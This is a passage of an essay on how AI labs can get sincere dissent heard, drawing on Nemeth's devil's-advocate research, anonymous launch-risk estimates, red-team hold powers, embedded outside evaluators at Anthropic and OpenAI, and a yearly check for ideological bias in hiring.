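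The experimenters scripted all the arguments, and the dissenter's were identical in both conditions. Participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers coded which were original and which repeated what others had said. The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their first opinion, whereas sincere dissent did more to make them consider other possibilities.

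Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position and one known to agree with it. People proposed more and better solutions in response to the sincere dissenter than to any of the other three. Even a real sceptic may therefore lose some of her influence if her manager appoints her to argue the sceptical case.

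Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. She also says that one person who challenges a unanimous majority makes others freer to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong.

These experiments support hiring people who disagree, but they measured thoughts and proposed solutions, not whether an organisation made better decisions. The participants also had no shares that would lose value if they delayed a launch, and they didn't have to work with the dissenter the next day.

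### Getting disagreement into the room

People with doubts may still keep quiet once the chief executive has spoken. Before a launch meeting, a lab could ask everyone to estimate anonymously how likely the model is to cause a serious incident. Suppose six people answer 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 30%. The 30% answer is more useful to know than the average of about 7%. The chair should show all the answers and read out the reasons submitted with them.

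The blog post *conviction by proxy*, from Before the Meeting, argues that an anonymous doubt works like sincere dissent because someone in the room really holds it. This is the blogger's assumption rather than one of Nemeth's findings. In a team of six, colleagues may also recognise who wrote the doubt.

A red team, which tries to break a system before outsiders do, gives objectors more power if it can put a launch on hold. In the previous section's invented example, staff stopped a dangerous launch only 24% of the time because they had to complete four steps, each with a 70% chance of success. If only two of those steps, noticing and reporting the problem, were needed to trigger a hold, the figure would be 49%. The chief executive could still overrule the red team, but should have to give the board written reasons. The team's bonuses shouldn't depend on launches.

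### The promised outside evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

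Anthropic has made more progress. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started to receive this access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. Weeks earlier, when METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

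The first results were mixed. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely states its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The arrangement therefore let outsiders disagree in public about something important, although readers can't check much of their reasoning.

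METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, only access and free use of models, but money could make other evaluators less independent. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and already runs a joint business group with it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

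OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers assessors access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each needs. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that these are short pilots and that none includes a check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo has six people there for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

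These limits matter because outsiders can't help staff who disagree without hearing from them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before talking substantively with that person. An employee worried about losing her job is unlikely to contact Apollo on those terms. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

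### What disagreement costs

Dissent takes time. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that debated opposing plans, but took longer to finish. A lab can limit the delay by setting one deadline for written objections and another for the reply. In an emergency, staff should follow the agreed plan and raise objections afterwards.

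Outsiders may also struggle to understand the work. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on-site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. Longer access would help, as would pairing each outsider with an employee who knows the system but doesn't control what the outsider reads.

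The most serious objection is that a lab may lose its mission if it hires people who don't care about it. The conduct question doesn't fully solve this, since a candidate may have made sacrifices for a purpose that conflicts with the lab's. The lab can tell every candidate what the mission commits it to and ask whether they would refuse any part of the job. It may also need strong believers in a few leadership jobs, but an accountant who exposes false figures at some risk to herself protects the mission reasonably well even if she never thinks about AGI.

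### A yearly check

A lab could check each year whether it is rejecting people for their opinions in the values interview. Before that interview, an outside survey firm would ask candidates when they expect AGI. Answering would be voluntary, and the lab would see only totals. The firm would also receive the interview results, along with conduct scores from two raters who didn't know the candidates' forecasts.

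Suppose 400 candidates who passed the skills tests take part. Of the 160 who expect AGI within five years, 60% pass the values interview, compared with 30% of the other 240. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two groups have similar conduct scores, the interviewers are probably rewarding the forecast. If the group that expects AGI within five years has much better scores, the interview may be working as intended.

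| What to measure | Warning sign | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates among candidates with similar conduct scores | People who expect AGI later pass less than 80% as often | Too few candidates, or few sceptics answered |
| Interview scores and safety problems reported later | No relationship | Few employees found a problem to report |
| Range of forecasts among new hires and among everyone who passed the skills tests | Much narrower among new hires | Sceptics turned down their offers |
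| Launch decisions that an objection changed | None, although staff report objections anonymously | The objections were weak |

The 80% threshold comes from a rule of thumb that American regulators have long used to spot hiring tests with unequal results. The lab should choose its threshold before seeing the data. If the lab misses it two years in a row and interview scores still don't predict who reports problems, the screen is too narrow, because the lab is losing variety with no sign that it is gaining commitment.

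The check could also show that the interview isn't screening out disagreement. If both groups pass at similar rates but employees' forecasts converge after they join, the lab should look at who leaves and at how colleagues treat people who disagree.
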